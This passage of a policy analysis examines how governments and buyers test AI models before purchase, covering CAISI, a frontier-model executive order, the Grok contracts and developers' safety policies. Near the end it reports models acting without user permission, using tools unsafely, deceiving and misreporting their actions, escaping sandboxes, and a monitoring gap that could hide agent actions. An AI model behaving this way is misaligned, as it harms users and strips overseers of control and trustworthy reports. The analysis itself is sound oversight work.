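Other governments also put most of the work on the public body that uses the system. In Canada, a federal department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before it launches a system that makes or supports decisions about people. The assessment is a questionnaire about the system's purpose, data and effects, and the score places the system at one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter rules, such as review by outside experts and a larger role for human decision-makers. The directive behind the questionnaire also requires some testing, since departments must check for unintended bias before launch.

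Compliance appears to have been patchy. By spring 2024 the government had published fewer than 20 assessments, while a register compiled by Joanna Redden of Western University and her colleagues listed about 300 automated tools that federal bodies had used or tried. Some of that gap isn't noncompliance, because the directive doesn't apply to every tool or to most systems that predate it. But outsiders can't easily tell which tools without a published assessment should have one.

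The UK requires less. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a department publishes a record of what a tool does, who is responsible for it, what data it uses and what risks the department has identified. A department can complete the record truthfully without having tested the tool. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in February 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that they had published only 33 records by January 2025. Departments have published more since, but the slow start suggests that even a disclosure rule needs enforcement.

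The European Union's model contract clauses place the strongest requirements on suppliers. A group of public buyers, supported by the European Commission, developed them from the city of Amsterdam's terms and updated them in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who receives benefits, requires the supplier to identify risks and test the system before delivery, and allows the buyer to audit the supplier. If a city wrote these terms into a contract with Corvane and refused delivery after a bad test result, it would achieve gating through an ordinary purchase.

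However, public bodies can choose whether to use the clauses, and there seems to be no public count of the contracts that include them. The required tests concern the system's intended purpose, so a city that buys a tool for sorting benefit claims would learn whether it sorts them fairly, but probably not whether the underlying language model could help a hacker.

The table places each instrument at the highest level it requires of the developer or supplier, and shows separately what the public body must or may do.

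| Instrument | Required of the developer or supplier | Level | Role of the public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB M-25-21 | Nothing directly | None | Has to test high-impact uses and stop those that don't comply |
| OMB M-25-22 | Cooperation with monitoring, if the contract includes it | Disclosure | Should try out systems and monitor them |
| OMB M-26-04 | Policies, a model or system card and user guidance | Disclosure | Has to collect the documents |
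| Energy Department clause | A promise of political neutrality | Attestation | May end the contract |
| Defense Department guidance | Documents, and a reply to complaints within 15 business days | Disclosure | May demand a correction |
| GSA clause, March draft | Existing documents and regular checks of factual accuracy | Testing (accuracy only) | May test and suspend |
| GSA clause, final text | Documents on request and notice of weaker guardrails | Disclosure | May test and suspend |
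| Canada's impact assessment | Nothing directly | None | Has to assess the system and check for bias |
| UK transparency record | Nothing directly | None | Has to publish a description |
| EU model clauses, high-risk version | Tests before delivery, if the buyer adopts the clauses | Testing | May audit the supplier and refuse delivery |

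## What governments test, and whether bad results stop a purchase

The GSA clause lets agencies test the models they buy, but a typical agency has nobody who can test whether a model can break into a computer network. The US government does most of that testing centrally. Its main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within NIST in the Commerce Department.

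### What developers let the government see

CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, so five developers now take part, all voluntarily.

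CAISI gets better access than private customers. It can test a model before release, and developers frequently give it versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Refusals are therefore less likely to hide what a model can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies.

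By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It may have tested some models more than once, so the number of models tested could be lower than 40. Some evaluations may also have taken far more work than others.

These evaluations are real tests run by outsiders. Tillipman argues that developers cooperate partly to keep the government as a customer, but the agreements aren't conditions of any sale. NIST says they support "voluntary product improvements", so if CAISI finds that a model is good at hacking, the developer decides what to do about it.

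Developers sometimes act on the results of government tests. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found security flaws in its ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Such flaws take little work to fix, and leaving them in place would embarrass the developer. It is less clear what a developer would do if the only remedy were to hold back a model that had cost it hundreds of millions of dollars.

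### Tests for federal buyers

CAISI is also directly linked to purchasing by its March 2026 memorandum with GSA on evaluations for the USAi platform. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes methods for measuring performance, security and functionality in federal staff's actual work. CAISI will help develop guidelines for assessing a system before an agency deploys it and tools for measuring its performance afterwards. MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership* reports that CAISI will also choose and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing.

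CAISI's help with interpreting results may be the most useful part. A purchasing official who learns that a model scored 71 on a security benchmark doesn't know whether that score is a concern, and CAISI's staff could tell her.

GSA described the goal as helping agencies adopt AI "faster, more securely, and with greater confidence". GSA could still reject a bad model, but NIST's announcement sets no minimum score for including a model on the USAi platform. It is also unclear whether GSA sees the results of CAISI's national security tests. If it doesn't, an agency could choose a model on USAi because it summarises documents well, without learning that another part of the government had found it dangerously good at hacking.

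AI agents make these evaluations harder. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the correct flight. The agent may still have made a serious mistake, such as sending the traveller's passport number to the wrong website. To notice that mistake, a tester has to read the whole record of the agent's steps.

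### The executive order on frontier models

In June 2026 President Trump moved the decisive role in government testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's codebreaking and cybersecurity agency. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires officials to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations. Models above a certain threshold become "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director decides which ones qualify after consulting other officials.

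The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would be covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can help the government choose those partners.

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to partners, which may be well before public sale. Suppose Corvane, the invented developer, builds a model that is good at hacking and plans to give it to a group of power companies on 1 October and sell it to everyone on 1 November. The government could start testing on 1 September, 61 days before the public sale. Corvane wouldn't necessarily lose any time, because it could spend September on its own tests.

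The order doesn't specify what happens after an alarming result. It states that the section doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance", so officials can't use the section to forbid a release. Another section tells the government to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. An alarming result can therefore make a model more attractive to federal buyers, since a model that finds weaknesses in software is useful to people who have to repair them. The government needs some other way to judge whether the model is safe to use.

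The threshold also concerns only cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't apply to a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help a novice make a biological virus. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks more generally.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both help set the standard and apply it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that government-contracted research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, while officials keep the final decision. These centres don't take money from the developers, which avoids the conflict of interest that Duflo and her co-authors found among Gujarat's auditors. But they depend on the Pentagon, which buys the models, so they might be reluctant to criticise a product it wants.

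Secrecy can also keep test results from the people who oversee, build and buy AI models. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. She adds that developers without security clearance may not learn how their own models scored. Many purchasing officials would also lack clearance, so they might know that a model was tested but not how it scored.

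### What has happened since August

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but unpublished (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the document with a larger group of companies, and those present agreed to the arrangement (Fortune, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). Three unnamed sources said that only participating companies would get the details (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

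Most of what outsiders know about the document's contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026). During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, only some employees could use them, and detailed logs would record who did. Several officials would take part in the review instead of a single office. The document does not clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk.

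The security measures should make it harder to steal a model, but they don't show how good the tests are. The missing definitions matter more for purchasing, because a developer that doesn't know what counts as a national security risk can't fix its model in advance. If several officials share the review, it may also be unclear who is responsible for a bad decision.

The framework also excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest reason to test these models before release is that a government can't recall them afterward, though that is also a case for leaving them alone once they are out. The exclusion leaves a gap for federal buyers too, because a contractor can sell an agency a product built on an open model.

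There is one public sign that access now depends on talks with the government. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of US organisations and said it was coordinating with the government to extend access to others. Officials may be restricting access because test results worried them. The limit could also be a normal part of the trusted-partner scheme, or Anthropic's own caution. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without published results.

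### A small office with a new name

About a week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, though Tillipman notes that testing continued internally. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing.

By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered federal officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The centre had lost two directors, one fired within days of being hired in April. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the head of NIST was filling in.

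The centre's budget is $10 million a year. If it had that much throughout the 21 months between its first agreements and May 2026, and spent all of it on evaluations, its more than 40 evaluations would have cost less than $440,000 each on average. That would pay for a lot of automated testing, but a long laboratory trial with human novices could easily cost more. The budget also has to cover writing standards. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one developer doesn't see stronger government testing as a threat.

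The halt in publishing hurts buyers more directly than the budget does. The Associated Press compares AI with cars, which a federal agency crash-tests, sharing the data with the public. Car buyers can use those results without knowing any engineering. While CAISI published nothing, a state government or a hospital could benefit from its tests only if a developer chose to mention them, and developers are more likely to mention good results.

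Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. An administration that had already ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products might also be tempted to publicise a bad result about a developer it disliked but bury the same result about one it favoured.

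Others think the change could help, because it might give the centre more prominence and money. A warning that reaches the president's staff is also more likely to stop a purchase than one that stays in the Commerce Department, because the White House can tell the Pentagon and other agencies what to buy and the centre can't. That benefit depends on officials who want to hear bad news, and it would be easier to trust if the centre could publish its results whether or not the White House liked them.

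### The accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into systems they shouldn't, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring works. Each also promised to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls and an independent board committee oversee everyone involved. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

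The outside auditor judges whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is close to what Michael Power called the control of control. An auditor could confirm that Corvane has a team watching for hacking attempts, with alarms and a procedure for responding to them, without attacking the model to see whether the alarms go off. The accord doesn't prevent a company from hiring someone to run that test, and a good evaluator would insist on running it.

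The company also chooses the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. The auditor sends its reports to the board committee, whose members have a legal duty to the company and its shareholders. The members might well want to know about a dangerous fault, since an accident could ruin the company, but they have less reason to tell its customers.

When officials met the signatories on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, which may be a broader job than the accord describes. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each will aim to have its board committee review compliance by then, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

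These deadlines make it easy to see whether a company has appointed an auditor, but not whether the auditor is any good. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies, and that developers can limit an outside evaluator's access or stop using the evaluator. None of the four promises links an audit to a federal contract. An agency could create that link by asking to see the auditor's findings before it signs and by having CAISSI repeat a sample of the tests.

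### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISSI's. Like CAISSI, it relies on companies, most of them American, to give it access to their models voluntarily. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and still publishes some of its findings, so hospitals in Britain and the US can read them.

The institute's access to new models has become less secure. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it new models until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report that Enikos' *ΗΠΑ* relayed in Greek. Politico cited an unnamed person with knowledge of the matter and an unnamed senior US official, who said the government wanted to test the models and protect American systems before foreign partners received them. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a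 parliamentary committee that Anthropic hadn't given the institute Mythos 5.1, but said it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

Giving the British testers a model later does little harm if they still get it before release, but if they never get it, nobody outside the US government and the developer checks the result. If each institute independently had a 50 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw, both would miss it 25 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for one institute alone.

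The request also shows whose business matters most to developers. Both governments want early access, but the American government is a much larger customer and has shown it will punish a supplier. Anthropic appears to have gone along with the request even though it was still in court with the US government over its supply chain designation.

The institute has more money but still no power over purchases. It can't block a model's release, and a British department can complete its transparency record without asking whether the institute has tested the underlying model.

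### How Grok entered the federal government

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is the clearest case of federal testers and buyers reaching different conclusions. In July 2025, days after Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, 20 times CAISI's yearly budget. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic received similar contracts. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites an NBC report in which a former defence employee said that xAI was a late addition and lacked the track record that usually leads to such contracts.

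Microsoft's red teams spent that same month attacking Grok 4, and the company held back its general sale.

In September 2025 GSA agreed a price of 42 cents per agency for 18 months of Grok. Any federal agency could buy it at that price, so cost was no obstacle and agencies didn't have to negotiate their own terms. But while GSA was running safety tests on Grok, it did not have the model on its own platform, USAi. GSA had therefore made Grok easy to buy before it was ready to put the model on that platform. A purchasing agreement doesn't mean that agencies use a product, or have even tried it.

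In January 2026, researchers estimated that Grok had produced more than three million sexual images, including about 23,000 of children, and several state attorneys general opened investigations. On 23 February, Axios reported that the Pentagon and xAI had agreed that Grok could be used in classified systems.

Four days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that several agencies had raised concerns about Grok. Its account rests partly on unnamed sources. It said a classified NSA review had found "particular security concerns" that other models didn't have. People who had reviewed Grok for the government told the newspaper that Grok was more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a system relies on. The newspaper also reported that the Pentagon's head of responsible AI had circulated memos about Grok's safety and then stepped down, partly because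 he thought safety had become an afterthought in the department's rush to adopt AI.

Senator Warren asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ten questions on 15 March and requested answers by the 30th. She wanted to know what the GSA and NSA analyses had found, whether the Pentagon had made xAI fix the problems, and what would stop Grok from leaking secrets or contributing to targeting errors. She also asked whether the department had tested and evaluated Grok, as she said it typically does with other purchases. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a reply.

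Her letter is a set of questions from a political opponent, and most of its evidence comes from the press. The NSA's review is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the concerns were serious or fairly minor. Officials may have required extra safeguards. A classified network that isn't connected to the internet also removes some risks, such as private conversations appearing in Google search results, as happened with hundreds of thousands of Grok chats in 2025. Isolation does much less about data poisoning if the false data is already in the model or in the files it reads.

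The Pentagon also had a motive to accept a flawed product, because it wanted suppliers that would allow any lawful use. The agreement came days before the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and commanders were already using Anthropic's model.

xAI signed its testing agreement with CAISI on 5 May, ten weeks after the report of the Pentagon deal. CAISI may have examined Grok before then, since anyone could use the public version. But the agreement that gives the government's civilian testers early access to xAI's models arrived after the military had decided to buy.

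### When the tester doesn't decide

Three large organisations tested Grok or had it tested, and all three had reason for concern. The results had different effects on the sale.

| Organisation | Who raised concerns | What it did about Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Its own red teams | Delayed general sale by 82 days, published a warning and added a filter |
| GSA | GSA officials, according to press reports | Had no Grok on USAi during safety tests, but had already agreed a price for all agencies |
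| Pentagon | The NSA and the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, according to press reports | Agreed to its use in classified systems |

Microsoft, which ran its own tests and made its own decision, was the most cautious in public. Its testers worked for the people who would take the blame for a bad launch. The NSA is part of the Defense Department but doesn't run the department's AI purchasing, and it isn't clear whether the officials who approved Grok had read the NSA's review. CAISI is even further removed from those purchasing decisions because it is in a different department.

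Three cases are too few to show that this distance was the cause. Microsoft could offer its customers dozens of other models while it waited, whereas the Pentagon was about to lose one of its few suppliers. Microsoft also eventually sold Grok despite its testers' findings.

There are good reasons to keep testers separate from buyers. A team that has promised its commander a new tool by June will be tempted to read an ambiguous result as a pass. An independent tester has less to lose from a bad result. But the separation becomes a problem when the buyer can ignore the result without having to explain why.

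Federal policy already addresses this for some civilian systems. An agency can continue a high-impact use that doesn't meet the requirements of OMB's M-25-21 only if its chief AI officer grants a waiver, so a named official answers for the decision. The memorandum exempts national security systems, but the Pentagon could adopt a similar rule for classified purchases. Before a contracting officer signed, a senior official would have to read the NSA's findings and record which ones the supplier had fixed and which the department had chosen to accept. The record could stay classified, as long as the congressional committees that oversee the Pentagon could read it.

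## Whether existing safety tests are owed to buyers

Frontier developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release, and they would probably do some of this even if no customer asked. Crediting buyers with a test requires knowing what the developer would have done if buyers had not asked for it, which nobody can observe.

Developers usually face several pressures to test at once. Suppose Corvane begins testing its medication assistant for overdose advice in March. A hospital had asked for such a test in January, Corvane had revised its own safety policy in February, a new law had taken effect the same month, and newspapers were reporting that advice from a rival's chatbot had poisoned someone. Any one of these might have been enough to prompt the testing. If at least two were, Corvane would have tested the assistant even without the hospital's request, although it did exactly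 what the hospital wanted.

The clearest evidence would come from a rule that applied to some developers and not to others. For example, if GSA required a named test and its suppliers went from four safety tests per model to seven over the next year, while developers with no federal business went from four to six, the rule would account for about one of the three added tests. No such comparison seems to exist, and it would be hard to make because nearly every large US developer sells to the federal government or wants to. That leaves three weaker kinds of evidence: whether the demand came before the test, whether developers with more demanding customers test more, and whether developers test for the hazards buyers ask about.

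### Which came first

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and METR counts four more that have joined since.

Federal purchasing rules came later. The Biden administration's minimum practices for federal AI, which Schoemaker criticised, date from 2024, and OMB's current memoranda on using and buying AI date from April 2025. OMB didn't tell agencies to collect a model or system card until December 2025, 27 months after Anthropic's first policy. Some expensive evaluations also predate the April memoranda, including Anthropic's trials of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, helped novices with tasks related to biological weapons.

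The published rules therefore can't have caused the first policies or the first large tests, though the government may have encouraged them in another role. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would attack their own models to look for biological, cyber and other risks. The White House was acting as a possible regulator and attached no contracts to the promise.

The dates are less helpful in showing whether buyers prompted testing at developers that started late. xAI published a draft policy in February 2025 that was mostly placeholders, and a fuller one in August, a month after it won its Pentagon contract. But the EU's obligations also began in August, and by then, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI was six months past the deadline it had set itself under the Seoul promises. Private demands are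 even harder to date, since a bank could have asked OpenAI for test results in 2022 without anyone else hearing of it.

Anthropic (2026) has said it hoped its policy would force it to build safeguards in time, encourage competitors to do the same, create agreement about the risks, and prepare for later cooperation with governments. Customers aren't on this list. A company may prefer to give high-minded reasons in public, but Anthropic would have had little reason to hide demand from customers, since it would have made good advertising.

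### Who asks for a test of each hazard

The table compares the known demands of buyers and hosts with the hazards covered by frontier AI rules in the EU, California, New York and Illinois, and by the twelve developers' policies that METR compared in December 2025.

| Hazard | Buyers and hosts that ask for a test | Frontier AI rules | Developers' policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaks | Business customers and US agencies, mostly through security audits | None | None |
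| Bias | Banks, some hospitals, Canadian departments; US agencies for political slant | EU | 2 of 12 |
| Hateful, sexual or violent content | Microsoft, for models it sells directly; buyers that want an AIUC-1 certificate | None | 1 of 12 (child sexual exploitation) |
| Jailbreaks | Microsoft; buyers that want an AIUC-1 certificate | Indirectly, through safeguards | Indirectly, through safeguards |
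| Biological weapons | No known condition of sale; US and UK institutes test by agreement | All four | 11 of 12 |
| Hacking | No known condition of sale; US and UK institutes test by agreement | All four | 10 of 12, plus Cohere on malware |
| Loss of control | No known condition of sale | All four | 8 of 12, counting automated AI research |

Buyers ask mostly about the hazards in the top half of the table, while developers' safety policies deal mostly with those in the bottom half. If buyers had prompted the tests for biological weapons, at least a few should have been asking for them. Anthropic says it built one of its main safeguards, filters against chemical and biological requests, to comply with its own policy.

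The match in the top half is weaker evidence that buyers are responsible for the tests. Microsoft asks about hateful content and developers test for it, but they also have reason to test for it to avoid the kind of bad press xAI received in July 2025. A policy can also omit tests that a developer runs. Most developers test for bias and offensive answers as part of ordinary product work, but leave those tests out of documents about catastrophic risks.

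### Companies with demanding customers

If customers drive safety work, companies that depend on large and cautious clients should do more of it. Data from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) allow a rough check. The researchers scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether outsiders had red-teamed the company's models, and gave a point only where the company's own public documents showed that it had kept the commitment. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team then settled the rest.

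The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 and Anthropic scored 80, while Apple scored lowest with 13. Palantir, which has governments among its main customers, scored 37. IBM, Salesforce and Cohere, which sell mainly to businesses, scored between 43 and 53. If cautious clients were the main cause, one would expect roughly the opposite pattern.

The comparison is rough, though, because some of the questions suit companies that train frontier models much better than they suit Palantir or Salesforce. A firm with a few large clients may also share its test results with them privately, which would not count in the comparison.

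Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed their models for all the risks named in the promises, but all 16 companies reported what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this reporting to market forces. Market pressure therefore seems to produce documentation, most reliably the kind that helps sell the product.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for the eight that signed two months later. The researchers suspect that the early signers' ordinary practice was already closer to the promises. Any purchasing rule that developers can choose to meet has the same problem, because developers who are already careful volunteer, and the rule then appears to be the reason for their care.

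The evidence stops in December 2024, so it can't show whether the purchasing rules of 2025 and 2026 changed anything. But it would be a good baseline if someone asked the same companies the same 30 questions now, to see whether the federal suppliers had improved more than the others.

### What the frontier laws require

Legislation is a more plausible cause of recent testing than purchasing is, because the laws cover the hazards in the bottom half of the table. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the main laws.

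| Law | Applies from | Tests | Reports | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models posing systemic risk | August 2025 | Model evaluation and risk assessment | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Optional in the Act; required by the Code, with exceptions |
| California S.B. 53 | January 2026 | Assessment of catastrophic risks | Published safety framework; incidents, usually within 15 days | Optional, but the developer has to disclose whether it used one |
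| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Assessment of catastrophic risks | Published safety framework; incidents within 72 hours | Optional, with the same disclosure |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Approved by June 2026 | Assessment of catastrophic risks | Published safety framework; incidents, usually within 15 days | Required |

The EU's strictest duties start at a tenth of the computing power that triggers the California and New York laws, so they cover more models. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and a signatory can skip outside evaluation if its model resembles one already judged safe or if it can't find qualified experts.

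Early drafts in the United States went further. New York's bill would have required developers to hold back high-risk models, and both New York and California considered mandatory outside evaluation. Legislators removed all of these provisions after the industry opposed them. The remaining requirements are close to disclosure, though developers must also assess risks, using methods they largely choose themselves.

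The first safety policies predate these laws, so the laws can't explain them any better than purchasing can. The policies partly shaped the laws. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Edelman observed something similar when courts took their idea of fair treatment from employers' own procedures. A law of this kind could still make it harder for a developer to stop following its safety policy, since a company that has published a framework under S.B. 53 has to follow it.

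Anthropic's response shows how a company can limit that effect. Shortly before S.B. 53 took effect, it published a separate compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks companies' safety promises, calls it much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its tiers of risk. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every 26 minutes at the revenue of nearly $20 billion a year that Gallagher cites.

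This looks like the ceremonial paperwork that Meyer and Rowan wrote about, which made organisations appear to do more than they did. But Anthropic seems to have promised the state less than the company does. A buyer who asked for its "legal compliance framework" would get the weaker of its two documents.

### Releases that stopped in 2026

Frontier developers did hold models back in 2026. In April Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a group of vetted organisations, because the model could find thousands of security holes in widely used software without human help. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled this, and that another company might have decided differently. Dario Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back from February to June, as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker* on Tech Trenches,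 a sceptical commentator's blog.

No buyer is known to have asked for the restriction, and customers who wanted the model had reason to dislike it. Anthropic's written policy does not obviously explain it either, since the company had removed references to cyber operations from the policy that February. The restriction seems more likely to have come from Anthropic's own judgement of the danger and of how a disaster would make it look.

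OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test result stopping a launch. The company had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. On 28 September it said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had made the model more persistent on hard tasks, but in tests it sometimes carried on without asking the user for permission. It also used outside tools when this was unsafe (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). It was more deceptive than the model before it, sometimes misreporting what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). By November OpenAI was selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

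None of these accounts mentions a customer. They point to OpenAI's own researchers, to a series of incidents in which its agents got into other organisations' systems, and to politics, since the announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump.

Yet business customers would object strongly to these faults. A hospital would not keep an agent that changed a prescription without asking and then reported that it hadn't. Safety researchers see the same behaviour as an early sign of operators losing control of a model. With agents, the hazards buyers ask about therefore begin to overlap with those safety policies cover, although the hazard table separates them. Pressure from buyers may come to matter more for loss of control than it has for biological hazards.

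OpenAI also interrupted its training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company slowed training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after another model reached the internet, and it resumed on 1 October. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, later disclosed several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A purchasing official who had asked only for a system card would have learned little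 of this, because a card describes a finished model.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the first stage of training its next one from November to January. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay in training and complained of "costly delays" in launching models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company had been on the stock market for eleven days. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that its shares rose 15.9 per cent that Monday. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the company also faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies.

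The rise in the share price may have had little to do with safety. An index provider was adding Anthropic's shares that day, which forced some funds to buy them. Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and that nobody outside the company can confirm training would otherwise have started in November. A buyer could hardly treat the pause as evidence of gating without seeing the test or the standard behind it.

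### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had moved the other way in February, when it rewrote the policy it had started in 2023. The new version drops a pledge to pause training or release if the company's models became more dangerous before it had matching safeguards in place.

It gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, it blamed a political climate hostile to regulation. Third, it said no company could build the safeguards for the highest levels of danger on its own. The research organisation RAND had described one of the security standards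 involved as "currently not possible".

These reasons stemmed from competition, since Anthropic expected to fall behind and lose its influence over safety if it paused and others didn't. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, as saying the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But a threshold that triggers a very costly pause gives a company a motive to find that its model falls just below it. A buyer would strengthen that motive by making purchases depend on such a threshold.

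xAI had a rule of this kind in its policy of August 2025. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model built for coding. A later model scored 49 per cent. There is no public sign that the Pentagon or GSA, both of which had agreements with xAI by September, objected.

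Williams and Freund were critical of Anthropic's revision at first but came to view it more favourably. The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it would grade itself on. They also thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, because the old policy let it lower its standards if competitors didn't match them. Karnofsky similarly writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its commitments. On the scale of four responses, Anthropic moved from a promise of gating towards disclosure.

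Customers contributed to this, but not by asking for safety. A pause is expensive largely because customers can switch to a rival with a better model. The change came in the same month as the Pentagon's ultimatum, but Anthropic didn't link the two, and the ultimatum was about permitted uses, not testing.

There is also no public sign that any customer had made the old pledge a condition of buying. If a bank, for example, had written the pledge into a contract, Anthropic would have needed the bank's agreement to drop it before the contract ended. The pledge appeared only in Anthropic's own policy, so the company could withdraw it by publishing a new version.

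### What customers cause without asking

A defender of purchasing pressure can reply that developers guess what customers will reject and test for it before anyone complains, so the strongest demand may never appear in a letter or contract. For example, OpenAI could have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it knew how business customers would react to an agent that exceeded its instructions.

Developers may run some safety tests because they expect buyers to want them. This is plausible and nearly impossible to disprove, but outsiders can check whether the tests look for faults that customers would notice, as they should if anticipated demand is the reason for them. Anticipated demand explains tests of whether an agent ignores its instructions much better than it explains a long laboratory trial on viruses, whose results most customers would never see.

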